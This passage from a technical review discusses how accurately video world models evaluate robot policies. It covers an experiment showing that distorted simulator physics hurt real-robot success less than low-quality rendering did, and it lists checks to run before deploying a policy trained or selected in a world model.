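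Other world models overrate policies instead, consistent with the optimism about failed actions described earlier. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in both of the models it tested than on a real robot. In *DreamTrue*, the baseline models showed failed grasps as successes, so they overrated the weakest policies most. Underrating strong policies and overrating weak ones both make the policies look more alike than they are, so a small further error can reverse their ranking.

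An evaluation can also miss the conditions in which a policy fails. Liu and colleagues moved a bowl to positions outside the range in the world model's training data. A fixed policy's success in the simulator fell from 17 of 25 trials to none. The original world model still estimated a 36% success rate, while the aligned one estimated 4%.

How the video is generated can also matter. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies in several world models. When generation used only two denoising steps, some of the models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on a real robot.

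World models can evaluate robot policies accurately. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* trained a world model on failures as well as successes. The model's estimates of six policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with their real results, over 90 matched sessions each. The model received action sequences that the policies had already produced, so its prediction errors could not change a policy's next action. In *PlayWorld* (2026), where policies respond to the generated video, the correlation with real success rates was 0.88.

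These studies show that errors in a world model can mislead an evaluation, but none changed a simulator's physics to test whether the resulting error passed through the world model to the policy. *PrimeSim* also takes the ranking it treats as correct from a simulator, so its test is circular in the way described earlier.

### Robots trained with almost no gravity

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, did change the physics, and measured the effect on a real robot. They trained a vision-language-action model, a policy that receives a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It learned to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations per task and had no real training data for these tasks. **The policy learned directly from the simulator, with no video world model in between.**

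In the distorted version, the team lowered gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, and raised restitution from 0 to 0.2. An object nudged at 1 centimetre per second would slide a metre in this simulator, compared with a hundredth of a millimetre under standard physics. The team also trained policies with standard physics and rendering that took less computation. The medium setting keeps ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light through the scene, but uses fewer light samples. The low setting turns ray tracing off.

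The table gives success rates on the real robot, calculated from the reported counts. Each figure for the cup covers 520 trials, and each of the others covers 260. The trials included changes to the background, lighting and objects, as well as added clutter.

| Task | Standard | Medium rendering | Low rendering | Distorted physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 49.6% | 46.2% | 13.1% | 40.4% |
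| Placing a cup | 41.0% | 23.1% | 14.6% | 36.2% |
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 11.5% | 7.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Stacking two bowls | 63.1% | 55.0% | 41.9% | 59.2% |
| Picking up two bottles | 23.8% | 19.2% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of tasks | 37.8% | 30.2% | 15.2% | 30.1% |

Low-quality rendering reduced performance by 22.7 percentage points on average, and distorted physics reduced it by 7.7. Jin and colleagues conclude that visual fidelity matters more than accurate physics for transfer to the real world. The comparison is striking because the low setting is an ordinary renderer, whereas no developer would use such distorted physics by accident. Jin and colleagues also call the gain from medium to high-quality rendering marginal, but at 7.6 points it is about as large as the gain from correct physics. It is that large mostly because of the cup.

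The choice of scenes mattered even more. All the policies in the table were trained with random backgrounds, lights, clutter, camera positions and table heights. Without this variety, average success was about 7%. For these tasks, then, sampling error reduced success the most and dynamics error the least.

### Which tasks depend on the physics

The average combines very different results across tasks. Distorted physics reduced successes by 6% for the bowls (which could be chance), 12% for the cup, 19% for the bell, 50% for the bottles and 77% for the hammer.

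A policy that imitates demonstrations doesn't have to predict what an object will do. Reaching for a bell requires much the same movement whatever the gravity, and the simulated physics affects only what the camera records after contact. Demonstrations of swinging a hammer or handling a bottle may depend more on the physics, because the hammer has to stay in the hand and the bottle can tip or slip.

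The distortions may also have partly cancelled out. To hold an object of mass m, each of two fingers must press with a force of at least

N = m·g / (2μ)

With gravity of 9.81 m/s² and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fingers must press with 9.8 newtons per kilogram to hold an object up. In the distorted simulator they must press with 25 newtons per kilogram, only 2.5 times as much, because the objects weigh almost nothing. Low friction matters far more when the arm accelerates, because low gravity reduces an object's weight but not its mass. At any given acceleration, the fingers must press 500 times as hard as usual to keep the object from slipping sideways. Testing gravity, friction and restitution separately would show which of them the policies were sensitive to.

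In their planar-pushing study, Wei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that accurate physics may matter more than visual fidelity. They expect tasks with a firm grasp, or tasks that mainly require recognizing objects, to suffer less from inaccurate physics. The results for the bowls and the cup fit this expectation, but those for the hammer and bottles show that a grasp doesn't always protect a policy. Both studies are also limited by the lack of a common unit for comparing a change in rendering with a change in physics.

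The result probably does not extend to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the consequences of its actions. If a loose grip works in the simulator, the policy can learn to use one. Jin and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning in the simulator, which raised the average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%. They did not repeat this training with distorted physics.

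It also does not show that a world model trained on the same clips would be harmless. A policy trained by imitation has to output only the arm's movements, but a world model also has to predict the object's. If an object in the clips slides for a metre after a light touch, the world model would learn to predict that slide, and a planner would then act on the prediction. To test the whole chain, researchers could train one world model on the standard clips and another on the distorted ones, train a policy inside each, and compare the policies on the real robot.

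### Checks before deployment

The experiments support several checks on a policy that has trained in a world model, or that a world model has selected:

- **Replay the policy's own actions.** Developers can take action sequences that succeeded in the generated video and carry them out from the same starting positions, as in *GroundedDream*. A growing gap between predicted and actual success during training is a warning of exploitation. The replay should take place on a real robot where that is safe, or otherwise in a different physics engine from the one that made the training clips. An engine that shares the error would confirm it.
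- **Test actions that no expert would choose.** A model that predicts demonstrations well may fail on the actions that a planner or a half-trained policy tries. The test should cover the actions most likely to benefit from a known engine error, such as throws if the engine gets bounces wrong.
- **Check the ranking where the choice is made.** Before relying on a world model to compare policies, developers need several policies with known real success rates, including strong ones close together. They should also change the starting positions, because a model can rank policies correctly in familiar scenes and miss a complete failure in new ones.
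- **Limit how far the policy can move from the data.** *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends allowing policy updates only where the world model has enough support from its training data. A thorough search outside that region is likely to find the model's errors first.
- **Run enough real trials.** In *GroundedDream*, 200 trials per policy were enough to distinguish success rates of 39% and 51%. With 20 trials per policy, the same difference would amount to two or three successes, which could easily be chance.
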